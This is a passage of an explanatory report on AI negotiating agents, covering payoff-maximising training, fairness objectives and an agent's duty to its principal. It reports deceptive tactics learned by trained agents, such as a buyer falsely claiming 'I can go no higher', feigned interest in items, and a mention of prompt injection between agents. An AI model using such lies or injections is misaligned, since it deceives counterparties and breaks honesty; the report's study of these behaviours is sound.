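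Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could start with a program that blocks any offer or acceptance outside the principal's limits, which would remove the most costly mistakes. If the weaker agent still lost, they could make it open at the price the stronger model would have chosen. Any remaining gap would have to come from how the agents responded to each other, and they could read the transcripts to see whether the stronger one had bluffed, threatened or conceded more slowly.

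### Who will have the better agent

The consequences for society depend on who has the stronger models. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue that people can be unequal in whether they have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. Unlike earlier tools, an agent acts in its owner's place and can compete directly with other people's agents. Someone with a weak agent may therefore lose money to someone with a better one, rather than just work more slowly, as they would with a slow computer.

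The experiments in this section support the argument about agent quality but provide little evidence about the effect of having more agents. A landlord with a hundred agents could negotiate with every applicant at once and keep the best offer, while each applicant has one agent and needs somewhere to live. That would improve the landlord's position even if all the agents used the same model.

None of the experiments shows that existing inequality will grow. That would require wealthier people to have the better agents, and Project Deal assigned its models at random. Wealthier people could plausibly have better agents where better models cost more. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also identify greater inequality as a risk if markets of agents develop without deliberate design and remain closely tied to the human economy.

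Sharp and colleagues recognise that agents could also narrow existing gaps. Many people dislike haggling, do it badly or never try, and even a mediocre agent might get them a better price than they would get alone. Project Deal can't test this, because nobody in it bargained for themselves. Haiku's users did worse than Opus's, but they may still have done better than they would have without an agent. Forty-six per cent of participants said they would pay for such a service.

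## Does training a model to maximise its payoff make its deals less fair?

Training a model to maximise its payoff often makes its deals less fair, because much of its extra payoff comes out of the other side's share. The other side usually loses less than the trained model gains, though, because training also removes mistakes and secures deals that would otherwise have failed. In one 2026 study, the split was about the same after training as before.

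### How payoff training works

Researchers train bargaining agents with reinforcement learning, which doesn't require demonstrations of how to bargain. The model plays thousands of negotiations, and a program scores each one by how much the model's side gained. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring negotiations. In a common version, the model negotiates the same sale eight times, and the program compares each score with the average of the eight.

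A simple reward for a buyer's agent is its surplus share:

reward = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's cost), or 0 if there is no deal

In the camera sale, where the surplus is 20, the buyer's agent gets a reward of 0.5 at a price of 50 and 0.95 at a price of 41. The seller's cost only sets the scale of the reward, and the formula has no term for the seller's gain. The seller can affect the reward only by refusing a deal.

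Suppose the buyer's agent can settle at 50 every time, or hold out for 41 and close 60% of its deals. Holding out raises the buyer's average gain from 10 to 11.4, so training reinforces it, while the seller's average gain falls from 10 to 0.6. Settling earns the buyer more only if holding out closes fewer than about 53% of deals.

### Books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook trained networks far smaller than today's language models to negotiate. They first trained a model to imitate people, using 5,808 negotiations over books, hats and balls. The items were worth 10 points in total to each player, but the two players valued them differently. The researchers then trained a copy of the model to raise its own score in negotiations with the original, which stayed fixed.

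These are the average scores, with failed talks counted as zero:

| Agent | Opponent | Agent's score | Opponent's score | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation model | 5.4 | 5.5 | 87.9% |
| Payoff-trained | Imitation model | 7.1 | 4.2 | 89.9% |
| Imitation | People | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Payoff-trained | People | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Payoff-trained, with planning | People | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

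Against the imitation model, the trained agent gained 1.7 points and its opponent lost 1.3. Their combined score rose slightly, partly because they reached more agreements and partly because they divided the items better.

People were less willing to give in. The trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and many people chose to leave with nothing rather than accept it. As a result, both the agents and their human partners earned less than the imitation model and its partners had. The planning version, which simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing each message, got the best terms when it reached a deal, but more than four in ten of its negotiations ended without one.

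Lewis and colleagues also found many cases of feigned interest. In one, the agent valued only the two hats, at 5 points each. It asked for everything except the ball, then conceded the books, which were worth nothing to it, and kept the hats. It scored 10 points to its human partner's 6. No other division would have produced a higher combined score, so the bluff led to an uneven but fully efficient deal. The researchers had not programmed this tactic, and the people in the training data had generally been honest.

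### A buyer that learned to open at 10 dollars

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes training a modern language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, to maximise its payoff as a buyer. The seller was an unchanged copy of the model, and the program prevented it from selling below cost. The two bargained over 802 Amazon products during training, and the researchers tested the trained buyer on 128 others.

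The reward was the surplus share, with two additions. If the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, any deal scored below zero, so the agent had a reason to walk away. An offer above the budget ended the talks with a score of −1.

The study reports the first two rows of this table. The other two follow from them, because the seller gets whatever share of a sale the buyer doesn't.

| | Untrained buyer | Trained buyer |
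|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | 73.4% | 92.0% |
| Buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals | 23.9% | 83.9% |
| Buyer's average share, counting failed talks as zero | 17.6% | 77.1% |
| Seller's average share, counting failed talks as zero | 55.9% | 14.9% |

The buyer gained about 60 percentage points and the seller lost 41, so roughly 70% of the buyer's gain came from the seller. The rest came from deals that would otherwise have failed.

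The deals were already unfair before training, when the seller took about three-quarters of the surplus. Training the buyer to claim half would have made them fairer. But the buyer's reward keeps rising beyond an even split, and training continued until the buyer took a larger share than the seller had.

The agent's tactics changed in four phases over 60 rounds of training. In the first 12 rounds, its opening bids fell from near its budget to very low amounts. By round 20 they were so low that many sellers walked away. The agent then raised its opening bids a little, and the deal rate recovered. After round 30 it lowered them again, but it negotiated for longer and still closed about 90% of its deals.

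The researchers attribute this last phase to better persuasion, but the agent may also have learned which arguments work on one particular seller model. It kept an advantage against a GPT-5.4 seller that was not used in its training, with an average reward of 0.41, compared with −0.27 for the untrained buyer and 0.18 for GPT-5.4 as a buyer. The trained agent reached a deal in 75% of its talks, against 91% for GPT-5.4 as a buyer. The study also gives 0.41 as the trained agent's share of completed deals. The average reward and this share can't both be 0.41 when a quarter of the talks failed, so the exact advantage is uncertain.

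One pair of transcripts shows the change in style. The buyer had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that was listed at $70 and cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer offered $50, then truthfully named $56 as its maximum and paid it. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then offered $30, saying, "I can go no higher." The seller accepted, which gave the buyer 79% of the surplus.

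That statement about its limit was false. The trained agent also said it was "really tight on budget", but the sample message in its prompt contained almost the same words, so the agent had not invented this tactic.

Part of what the buyer learned was basic competence. It offered more than its budget in 10.4% of negotiations before training and in 0.1% after. When the seller was told to refuse almost every offer, training raised the deal rate from under 1% to 40%, which left both sides better off.

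### Training that left the split where it was

Bergemann and colleagues got a very different result in their bilateral-trade study. They first held a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five models that had not been specially trained to bargain. OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles, keeping 47.2% of the surplus as a buyer and 77.0% as a seller. Its share as a buyer stayed between 44% and 50% from the cheapest items to the most expensive.

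o3's results as a seller suggest that its share of near half was the most it could get from the weaker position, rather than evidence of fairness. Sellers named the first price, and o3 opened at about three times its cost on average. As a buyer, it also got sellers to accept a loss in 5% of the cases where no worthwhile deal existed. These results show that a model can bargain hard without payoff training, but they don't show o3's default behaviour, because the prompt recommended aggressive openings.

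The researchers then trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first imitated negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. They then practised against GPT-4.1, as buyer or seller at random, with this reward:

reward = 0.5 × valid format + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistent offers + surplus share

The surplus share counted as zero when talks failed or when the agent accepted a loss. These are two of the results against GPT-4.1:

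| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share of the surplus | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 14B seller's deal rate | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms, and most of them lost deals as a result. Reinforcement learning taught them to close deals again, at prices near the original ones. The 14B seller's share in completed deals was 39.4% before training and 40.2% at the end.

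Bergemann and colleagues argue that the reward favoured closing deals, because walking away always earned a surplus share of zero while any profitable deal earned something.

This explanation fits the 14B seller, which increased its own payoff by giving the buyer better terms. After imitation, it kept between 51% and 68% of the surplus in completed deals but lost half of its sales, so it averaged at most about a third of the available surplus. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 40%. The buyer's average rose far more, from at most 24% to 59%.

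The explanation doesn't work for the 8B buyer. After imitation, it reached a deal in 69.8% of negotiations and averaged about 28% of the available surplus across all negotiations. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 20.4% in the deals it completed, so training lowered its overall payoff and would have done so even if it had closed every deal.

The verifiable-rewards study also gave a reward of zero for failed talks, and its buyer's share more than tripled. The two studies used different opponents, model sizes and penalties for bad deals, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

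The 8B seller became easier to exploit after this training, and no new aggressive tactics emerged. In cases with no surplus, it made a deal with GPT-4.1 0.5% of the time after imitation and 4.0% after reinforcement learning. Its opponents almost never accepted a loss.

### How much the other side loses

The most detailed evidence on the other side's losses comes from *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026). The researchers trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers, which practised settling contracts with seven to ten terms against two OpenAI models. Each seller was rewarded for its own result, from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best. It received −0.3 for no deal and small penalties for badly formatted or slow talks. The researchers then tested each version in 1,152 negotiations against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, which were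 not used in training.

They also varied the learning rate, which sets how much each round of training changes the model. This table compares trained sellers with untrained ones of the same size, in negotiations that both completed:

| Seller's size | Learning rate | Seller's gain | Buyer's loss | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion | Standard | 0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 4.5 billion | Tripled | 0.088 | 0.055 | +0.033 |
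| 12 billion | Standard | 0.065 | 0.057 | +0.008 |
| 12 billion | Tripled | 0.077 | 0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion | Standard | 0.078 | 0.072 | +0.005 |
| 31 billion | Tripled | 0.080 | 0.039 | +0.042 |
| 2.3 billion | Ten times | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.000 |

With the same kind of reward, the seller's gain ranged from one that left the buyer no worse off to a pure transfer from the buyer. For the two largest models at the standard rate, the buyer lost about 90% as much as the seller gained, and the total value didn't measurably change. At the tripled rate, the buyer lost only about half as much as the seller gained, because the seller also found contracts with more total value.

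A higher learning rate isn't reliably better for buyers, though. The tripled rate cost them more with the 4.5-billion-parameter model, and the most extreme rate cost them the most. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once and gave the tripled-rate versions about half as many training steps, so chance or training length may explain some of these differences.

The larger sellers also learned to make detailed opening demands. At the tripled rate, the 31-billion model named contract terms in its first message in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26%, although the prompt told it to start conversationally. Those terms would have given the seller 0.757 if accepted unchanged, but the final deals gave it 0.135 less. The demands may not have caused the gains, since the 4.5-billion seller gained the most overall but opened this way in only about a fifth of its negotiations.

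In all of these experiments, the opponent stayed fixed while one side learned. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on profit as the buyer, as the seller, or as both at once. The trained agents got better deals, and the model that judged their conversations rated them less honest. When both sides trained together, they ended up bargaining aggressively, and prices favoured the seller. Their total gain was lower than before training, which in a plain sale means that more talks failed.

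If one firm trains its agent to maximise its payoff, its rivals and customers have a reason to do the same. This experiment suggests they could all end up with less to share.

### A score based on human preferences

Some researchers have tried to improve on pure profit as a measure of good bargaining. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, score a buyer's agent with a formula whose weights come from human judgements. They had published the same formula under another name in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025). With rounded weights, it is:

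MERIT = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × discount + 1.10 × match

The discount measures how far the price fell from the seller's first asking price towards the seller's cost. The match measures how similar the purchased item is to the one the buyer wanted, and equals 1 if they are the same.

MERIT has no term for the seller's gain. A lower price raises the score in two ways, by increasing the buyer's share of the surplus and by increasing the discount. Suppose the seller in the camera sale first asks for 70. A final price of 50 then scores 2.20, and a price of 41 scores 2.92. The maximum score of 3 requires a price of 40, which leaves the seller with no gain.

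The human preferences behind MERIT are those of buyers. Oh and colleagues recruited 180 people to compare pairs of negotiations from the buyer's point of view. MERIT predicted their choices with a score of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. MERIT therefore reflects what buyers want better than profit does, but it doesn't measure what people think is fair to both sides.

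The researchers wrote the MERIT formula into the buyer's prompt and, in a separate test, trained a model to imitate negotiations that people had preferred. They did not use MERIT as a reward for reinforcement learning. With the formula in the prompt, the average score of six recent models rose from 1.58 to 1.75 in single-product sales. The deal rate barely changed and the match was always 1, so nearly all of the improvement came from lower prices, at the seller's expense. With several products to choose from, the deal rate also rose, from 92% to 96%.

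Most of the simulated markets allowed agents to deceive each other. Oh and colleagues warn that training agents under such rules could teach them to lie.

### Hard bargaining in polite language

Payoff training can make a model both more competent and more aggressive. Better budget control, more completed deals and contracts with more total value are signs of competence. Extreme opening offers, false statements about limits and repeated demands are aggressive, even when the wording is friendly. For example, the Gemma seller trained with the highest learning rate began more than half of its messages with "I appreciate", but in the talks it failed to close, it kept making counteroffers without conceding anything.

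How aggressive an agent becomes probably depends on who it practises against. The imitation model in the 2017 experiment gave in to stubborn demands that people often resisted. If an agent's training partners refused low offers as often as people do in the ultimatum game, it could learn to make roughly even offers from a purely selfish reward, without the explicit fairness term that SocialRL and similar methods add.

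## What does a fairer deal cost the side whose agent offers it?

An agent that maximises only its principal's payoff will still offer a fairly even split if the other side refuses greedier offers often enough. In that case, the principal loses nothing by offering a fairer deal. In other negotiations, the principal loses some or all of what the other side gains. The size of the loss depends on whether the sides are settling one price or several terms, and on how readily the other side refuses offers.

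### A single price

Suppose the seller in the camera sale could get 59 but its agent settles for 50. The seller gives up 9, the buyer gains 9 and the total surplus is still 20. If the buyer would accept any price within its limit, the seller bears this loss however skilled its agent is at bargaining.

A principal who buys as often as they sell may get the money back. If sellers always closed at 59, a person who sold one camera and bought another would gain 19 on the first and 1 on the second. If everyone settled at 50, the same person would gain 10 on each. The total is 20 either way, so fairness costs this person nothing if other people's agents are also fair. But a shop that only sells would gain 9 less on every camera.

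### The risk of refusal

A hard offer may end the talks. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 dollars and the other side is certain to accept an even split. Demanding 80 beats the certain 50 only if the other side accepts more than 62.5% of the time. In general,

break-even acceptance rate = certain amount / amount demanded

| Amount demanded | Break-even acceptance rate | Demanding side's average | Other side's average | Average lost in failed talks |
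|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83.3% | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 70 | 71.4% | 50 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 55.6% | 50 | 5.6 | 44.4 |

At these acceptance rates, the principal does equally well with the hard demand and the even split, but the other side does far worse with the hard demand. Even when the hard demand earns the principal more, the difference can be small. If the other side accepts a demand of 80 in 65% of cases, the principal averages 52. An even split gives the principal 2 less on average and the other side 37 more.

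These are averages over many negotiations. Someone selling their only house may prefer a certain 50 to a gamble that averages 52.

A principal with a good fallback gives up more when its agent makes a fairer offer. If the principal would still get 20 from another deal after failed talks, demanding 80 has a higher expected payoff than a certain 50 whenever the other side accepts more than half the time.

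The cost also depends on the opponent. Against people in the ultimatum game, demanding 60% of the money usually earns more than offering half, but demanding 90% usually earns less. Against an opponent as compliant as GPT-4 was in NegotiationArena's one-round version of the game, a fair offer costs the principal almost half the money, so an agent that knows it is facing a compliant model has the strongest selfish reason to be unfair.

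### Several terms at once

When a deal has several terms, an agent can often give the other side a lot while losing little itself. Suppose a shop and its supplier are negotiating a delivery date and a payment date. Fast delivery is worth 70 points to the shop, and slow delivery is worth 30 to the supplier. Late payment is worth 30 to the shop, and early payment is worth 70 to the supplier. On either term, a date halfway between the two sides' preferred dates gives each side half its points for that term.

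| Deal | Shop | Supplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery, late payment | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Fast delivery, payment halfway | 85 | 35 | 120 |
| Fast delivery, early payment | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Both dates halfway | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If the shop's agent has been insisting on both terms, the shop loses 30 and the supplier gains 70 when the shop gives up late payment. If the two agents were about to settle halfway on both dates, the fairer deal of trading one term for the other leaves each side 20 better off.

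The shop would still prefer to win both terms. But the trade is worth 70 to the shop, so insisting on both terms has a higher expected payoff only if the supplier gives in more than 70% of the time. An agent also has to find such a trade before it can offer it, and the agents in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations mostly failed to find one.

In Anthropic's Project Swap, agents traded books for 201 employees, whose tastes differed (Colliander, 2026, *AI ska förhandla din lön*). Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus raised its result by six times as much, so principals lost much less by having a considerate agent than by having a weak one. The loss from being considerate would probably be larger in a sale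 where price is the only issue, because the agents would have no differences in taste to exploit.

### People, two language models and a program

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had people, language models and specially written programs play the same trading game. Each game had three players and two, three or four colours of chip, and each player started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. For every other colour, each player had a private value between 10 cents and a dollar per chip.

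The players took turns proposing a swap, such as six blue chips for four green, and made nine proposals in all. They could see everyone's chips and past offers, but they couldn't send messages. If both of the other players accepted, the program picked one of them at random.

The 216 human participants kept their gains from one of their two games as a bonus. Qian and colleagues then gave the same starting positions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and "Bayesian" agents, programs that update probabilities as they learn. For each possible swap, a Bayesian agent multiplied its own gain by the probability that someone would accept, then proposed the swap with the highest result. It used the answers to narrow down what the chips were worth to the other players. For example, if a player refused to give four green chips for four blue ones, the agent inferred that blue was worth no more than 50 cents to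 that player.

| Players in the group | Share of the maximum total gain | Typical proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | Asked for more chips than they gave, and often met refusal |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% | People: about one chip for one. GPT-4o: often gave more chips than it asked for |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Often gave more chips than it asked for |

In the three-colour game, GPT-4o reached 62% of the maximum and people reached 59%, but they made different kinds of proposals. Both language models tended to propose swaps that gained them little or lost them money, and some offered five chips for every one they requested. Other copies of the model usually accepted. People's proposals were closer to an equal exchange and more likely to be refused. In a survey afterwards, many people mentioned fairness or mutual benefit, although they cited profit about twice as often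 as collaboration.

The percentages Qian and colleagues report measure how much the three players in a group gained together. Each group contained only one kind of player, so when the paper says the Bayesian agents "extract the highest surplus", it doesn't mean they gained at another kind's expense. Suppose one player values a blue chip at 20 cents, another values it at 90, and both value a green chip at 50. If the first gives ten blue chips for ten green, it gains $3 and the other gains $4. If it asks for only five green chips, it gains 50 cents and the other gains $6.50. The total is $7 both times, so you can't tell from it who conceded.

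The Bayesian agents' success also depended on conditions that favour hard offers. A refusal used up one of nine turns but didn't end the game, and it gave the agent making the offer useful information. The other Bayesian agents accepted any swap that made them better off, however uneven. The same proposals would have been less profitable with people who refuse unfair offers on principle.

GPT-4o's generosity had a drawback even among copies of the model, because it often committed its chips early and then couldn't take a better swap later. In a mixed group, it might also have lost money to tougher players. Qian and colleagues warn of this but didn't test it. Both models date from 2024.

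Other comparisons between models and people had roughly similar results. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 of them and finds that models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to game-theoretic predictions than people were. This finding groups together very different behaviour, since an agent that accepts one dollar out of a hundred is close to the game-theoretic prediction but gets a very unfair deal.

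### Meeting a hard bargainer halfway

One kind of fair agent always meets the other side in the middle. This works well when the opponent does the same, but the agent gives away most of the surplus if the opponent opens with an extreme offer.

Suppose two agents are dividing 100 dollars. The fair agent begins by offering an even split. The hard agent demands 95 and then comes down by 2 each round. After each demand, the fair agent moves to the midpoint between its own last offer and that demand:

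| Round | Hard agent demands | Fair agent then offers | Fair agent would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 95 | 72.50 | 27.50 |
| 2 | 93 | 82.75 | 17.25 |
| 3 | 91 | 86.88 | 13.12 |

After three rounds, the fair agent has conceded almost 37 dollars and the hard agent has conceded 4. If the hard agent had not moved at all, it would have done even better:

offer after *n* rounds = 95 − 45 / 2ⁿ

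After three rounds, this gives an offer of 89.38. GPT-4 similarly tended to split the difference in NegotiationArena, so this weakness isn't purely hypothetical.

The fair agent could instead match the size of the other side's concessions, offering 50 dollars in the first round, 52 in the second and 54 in the third. This would protect its principal from a lopsided deal, but the two sides would still be 37 dollars apart, and the talks might fail.

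The agent could also ignore the offers and aim for an even split of the real surplus. But in a sale, it has to estimate the other side's limit, and the other side can lie about it. If the buyer in the camera sale claims a maximum of 48 when it is really 60, a fair seller with a cost of 40 will propose 44. The buyer then gains 16 of the 20 in surplus, and its lie works only because the seller wants to be fair.

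A fair agent can also make greedy demands less profitable than an even split by refusing some of them. If it accepts an 80–20 split of 100 dollars only 60% of the time, an opponent who demands 80 earns 48 on average, less than the 50 it could have had by splitting evenly. The fair agent averages 12 dollars against such demands, when it could have had 20 by always accepting. The policy benefits its principal only if opponents learn about it and change their offers. A stranger in a single deal has no way of knowing about it, so the refusals only lose the principal money.

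### Which agents would principals choose?

Tough agents do badly against each other, so principals might not abandon fair agents even if fair agents lose to tough ones. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice of agent as a game, called a meta-game. A player's only move is to pick an agent, which then does the bargaining.

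The researchers had agents negotiate how to divide items that each side valued differently, and used the results to estimate what each agent earns against each of the others. They then looked for an equilibrium, a mix of agents in which no principal could earn more by switching to a different agent.

In a made-up case, two agents called Fair and Tough negotiate over 100 dollars. Fair offers an even split but gives in to a tough opponent. Tough demands 80 dollars and never lowers its demand.

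| | Against Fair | Against Tough |
|---|---|---|
| Fair earns | 50 | 20 |
| Tough earns | 80 | 0 |

If everyone else uses Fair, a principal does better with Tough. If everyone else uses Tough, a principal does better with Fair. The two earn the same when 40% of agents are Fair:

Fair: 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 32

Tough: 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 0 = 32

At this mix, nobody gains by switching, although everyone would earn 50 if all the agents were fair. In 36% of negotiations, two tough agents meet and fail to reach a deal.

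An agent's regret is how much less it earns against the equilibrium mix than the best available agent does. Fair and Tough both have a regret of zero here. An agent that always asked for 20 and got it would have a regret of 12.

Smithline and colleagues compared nine versions of language models, along with simple rule-based programs and agents trained by reinforcement learning. They measured regret, welfare (the total value of the deals) and envy-freeness. They also repeatedly drew random samples from the results, a method called bootstrapping, to see how much the estimates would vary by chance.

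In this comparison, the models that were hardest to exploit, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, also achieved the best combination of welfare and fairness. A rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models.

This association comes from a few models, two of them from the same company, and doesn't show that fairness makes an agent successful. More likely, competent agents do well on every measure. When two sides value items differently, giving each side the items it values more raises the total payoff and removes most of the envy. Smithline and colleagues found that prompts with more strategic guidance reduced blatant mistakes, which fits this explanation.

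The association also does not always hold when one agent is much stronger than the other. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports on more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models divided items, bargained over treaties or agreed on a shared budget. More capable models raised the total gain but also took more from weaker opponents. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current leading models. Treaty bargaining was more stable than the other two games when the sides differed in ability.

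### Whose money is it?

An agent that lowers a price by 9 to be fair to a stranger gives up its principal's money, whereas a person who did the same would give up their own.

The case for loyalty is that the principal chose the agent to represent them, while the other side can look after itself or send its own agent. An agent also rarely knows which side needs the money more. If it gives away some of the principal's money without telling them, they will probably never find out, because they see only the final price.

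The law often holds human representatives to a similar standard. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a legal duty to put another person's interests first. Loyal Agent Evals, a framework for testing AI agents against legal standards, uses this duty as its baseline in 40 consumer scenarios and 7 business ones. In its Project Swap report, Anthropic compares agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients, as Colliander notes. The company suggests that agents may need something like the brokers' licensing exam, plus a test of whether they have understood their client.

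An agent can be loyal to its principal without lying. A buyer's agent with a limit of 60 can offer 45, explain why 45 is reasonable and decline to reveal its limit, but it can't honestly say that 45 is the most its principal can pay. The trained cologne buyer made this kind of false claim when it said it could go no higher than $30. Honesty will sometimes cost the buyer money too, because its agent can't bluff. But the other side's agent can rely on what it hears, and fewer worthwhile deals should fail because of a false claim about a limit.

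In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, the company writes that Claude should be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". Anthropic wants Claude to help the people it works with or on behalf of, and society too, without acting unsafely, unethically or deceptively. The company also argues that honesty matters even more for Claude than for a person, because people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems become more capable and influential.

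These principles would let a seller's agent in the camera sale hold out for 59 but not invent a rival buyer. They don't settle whether the agent should accept 50 when it could get 59. Caring about the world might favour the lower price, but being helpful to the seller counts against it.

According to *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, Claude should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions. This matters in a negotiation because the opposing agent may try prompt injection, as one did in the MIT competition.

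Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution but acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. The constitution covers the company's general-access models and doesn't fully fit some of its specialised ones. A model built to negotiate might therefore need its own guidance.

The case for considering the other side is strongest when a small sacrifice would help them a lot. At a 65% acceptance rate, restraint cost the principal $2 on average and gave the other side $37. Many people would make that choice when bargaining for themselves, so an agent that never makes it may represent their wishes poorly. The Project Deal participants who asked for friendly agents may have wanted this kind of restraint.

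The other side may also have a weaker agent, or none. It might not notice that it has agreed to a bad deal, which undermines the argument that it can look after itself.

Fairness can also benefit principals as a group. In the example with Fair and Tough, principals who each choose the best agent for themselves end up with 32 dollars, but they would all have 50 if every agent were fair. One company's model may negotiate for millions of people, often on both sides of the same deal, so that company can change how a large part of the market behaves, which no single principal can do. But if rival companies keep selling tough agents, its customers will lose out.

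Anthropic has reportedly asked law firms for advice. It wants to understand how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting the need for a reasonable outcome, the Financial Times reported in October 2026, citing two people familiar with the company's thinking. The company declined to comment, according to Colliander's summary of the report. It is also considering how often an agent should check with its principal during the talks, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic is working on "negotiation norms" for dealings between models.

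The company has explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. This would help with the question of duty, because a principal can give away their own money. The document could authorise the agent to settle for an even split whenever that costs less than 5 dollars, or to stop and ask before taking more than 80% of the surplus. Without such permission, an agent should be honest even when that costs its principal money, but it shouldn't make a costly gift on their behalf.

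Obvious mistakes need a separate rule. Suppose a private seller types a price of 4 for a camera when they mean 40. An agent loyal only to the buyer would accept at once. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most American states have adopted, a person who makes an error when dealing with an automated agent can often undo the transaction if the agent gave them no chance to correct the error. Loyal Agent Evals treats this protection as a minimum that a contract can't remove. The buyer's agent should therefore ask the seller to confirm the price. The buyer loses little by this, since they might have had to return the camera anyway.

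## Which objectives that penalise unequal payoffs have been tried?

Economists and computer scientists have several formulas that lower a score when payoffs are unequal. Researchers have tested them mainly on central planners and small game-playing programs. Language-model negotiators have changed their behaviour after training on their own payoff or on the two sides' total, but neither reward includes a term for the gap between their payoffs. Two figures of about 43% do not support the claim that such a term makes negotiations much fairer, though they seem to. One does not appear in the paper credited with it, and the other measures how well a network predicts inequality.

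### Penalties for being behind and for being ahead

The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula for people who dislike unequal outcomes. For two people, it is:

score = own payoff − envy × (amount behind) − guilt × (amount ahead)

The envy weight sets the penalty for getting less than the other person, and the guilt weight sets the penalty for getting more, so at most one penalty applies at a time. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives typical human estimates of 0.6 to 1.0 for envy and 0.2 to 0.3 for guilt.

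Suppose the surplus is 20, as in the camera sale, and the sides can split it 19–1 or 10–10. With a guilt weight of 0.25, the side that gets 19 scores 19 − 0.25 × 18 = 14.5, which is more than the 10 it would score with an even split. With an envy weight of 0.6, the side that gets 1 scores 1 − 0.6 × 18 = −9.8, so it would rather refuse and score zero.

In a sale, each unit of money that the side with the higher payoff gives up narrows the gap by two, so giving raises that side's score only if its guilt weight is above 0.5, which is higher than typical estimates for people. Envy has more effect, because a person with an envy weight of 0.6 refuses any share below 27%, and one with a weight of 1 refuses any share below a third. The risk of refusal gives even a selfish proposer a reason to be generous, as in the ultimatum game.

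A lower guilt weight is enough when a deal has several terms. In the earlier example of a shop and its supplier, moving from a 100–0 deal to a 70–70 deal lowered the shop's payoff by 30 and the gap between their payoffs by 100, so a guilt weight above 0.3 would make the shop prefer the even deal.

Some researchers have used this kind of formula to describe language models rather than to train them. *LLM economicus?* (2024) estimates envy and guilt from models' choices in the ultimatum game. Llama 2 13B refused every offer, which gave it an envy weight too large to plot. If those offers included even splits, envy can't explain the refusals, because the formula doesn't penalise equal outcomes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate preferences from such mistakes. It gives each model a single weight for the payoff gap, and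 a negative weight means the model seeks inequality.

### From the largest total to the worst-off side

Inequity aversion scores a deal from one side's point of view. Alpha-fairness, a family of formulas from research on computer networks, scores it for everyone at once:

score = sum of payoff^(1 − alpha) / (1 − alpha)

When alpha is 1, the formula uses the sum of the payoffs' logarithms instead. Alpha sets how much extra weight goes to whoever has less. These are the scores for the two splits of 20, along with a choice in which equality reduces the total:

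| Alpha | What it maximises | 19–1 | 10–10 | 30–10 | 16–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Total payoff | 20 | 20 | 40 | 32 |
| 1 | Proportional fairness | 2.94 | 4.61 | 5.70 | 5.55 |
| 2 | More weight on the smaller payoff | −1.05 | −0.20 | −0.133 | −0.125 |
| Infinity | The smallest payoff | 1 | 10 | 10 | 16 |

At alpha 0, the 19–1 and 10–10 splits score the same, and at any higher alpha, 10–10 scores better. The exact choice of a positive alpha therefore matters only when an even deal lowers the total payoff. For example, 30–10 scores better than 16–16 under proportional fairness (alpha 1) but worse at alpha 2.

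An alpha of 1 means maximising the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs, which gives the same answer as maximising their product. If the payoffs are gains over the disagreement points, that answer is the Nash bargaining solution, which some settlement tools use to propose deals.

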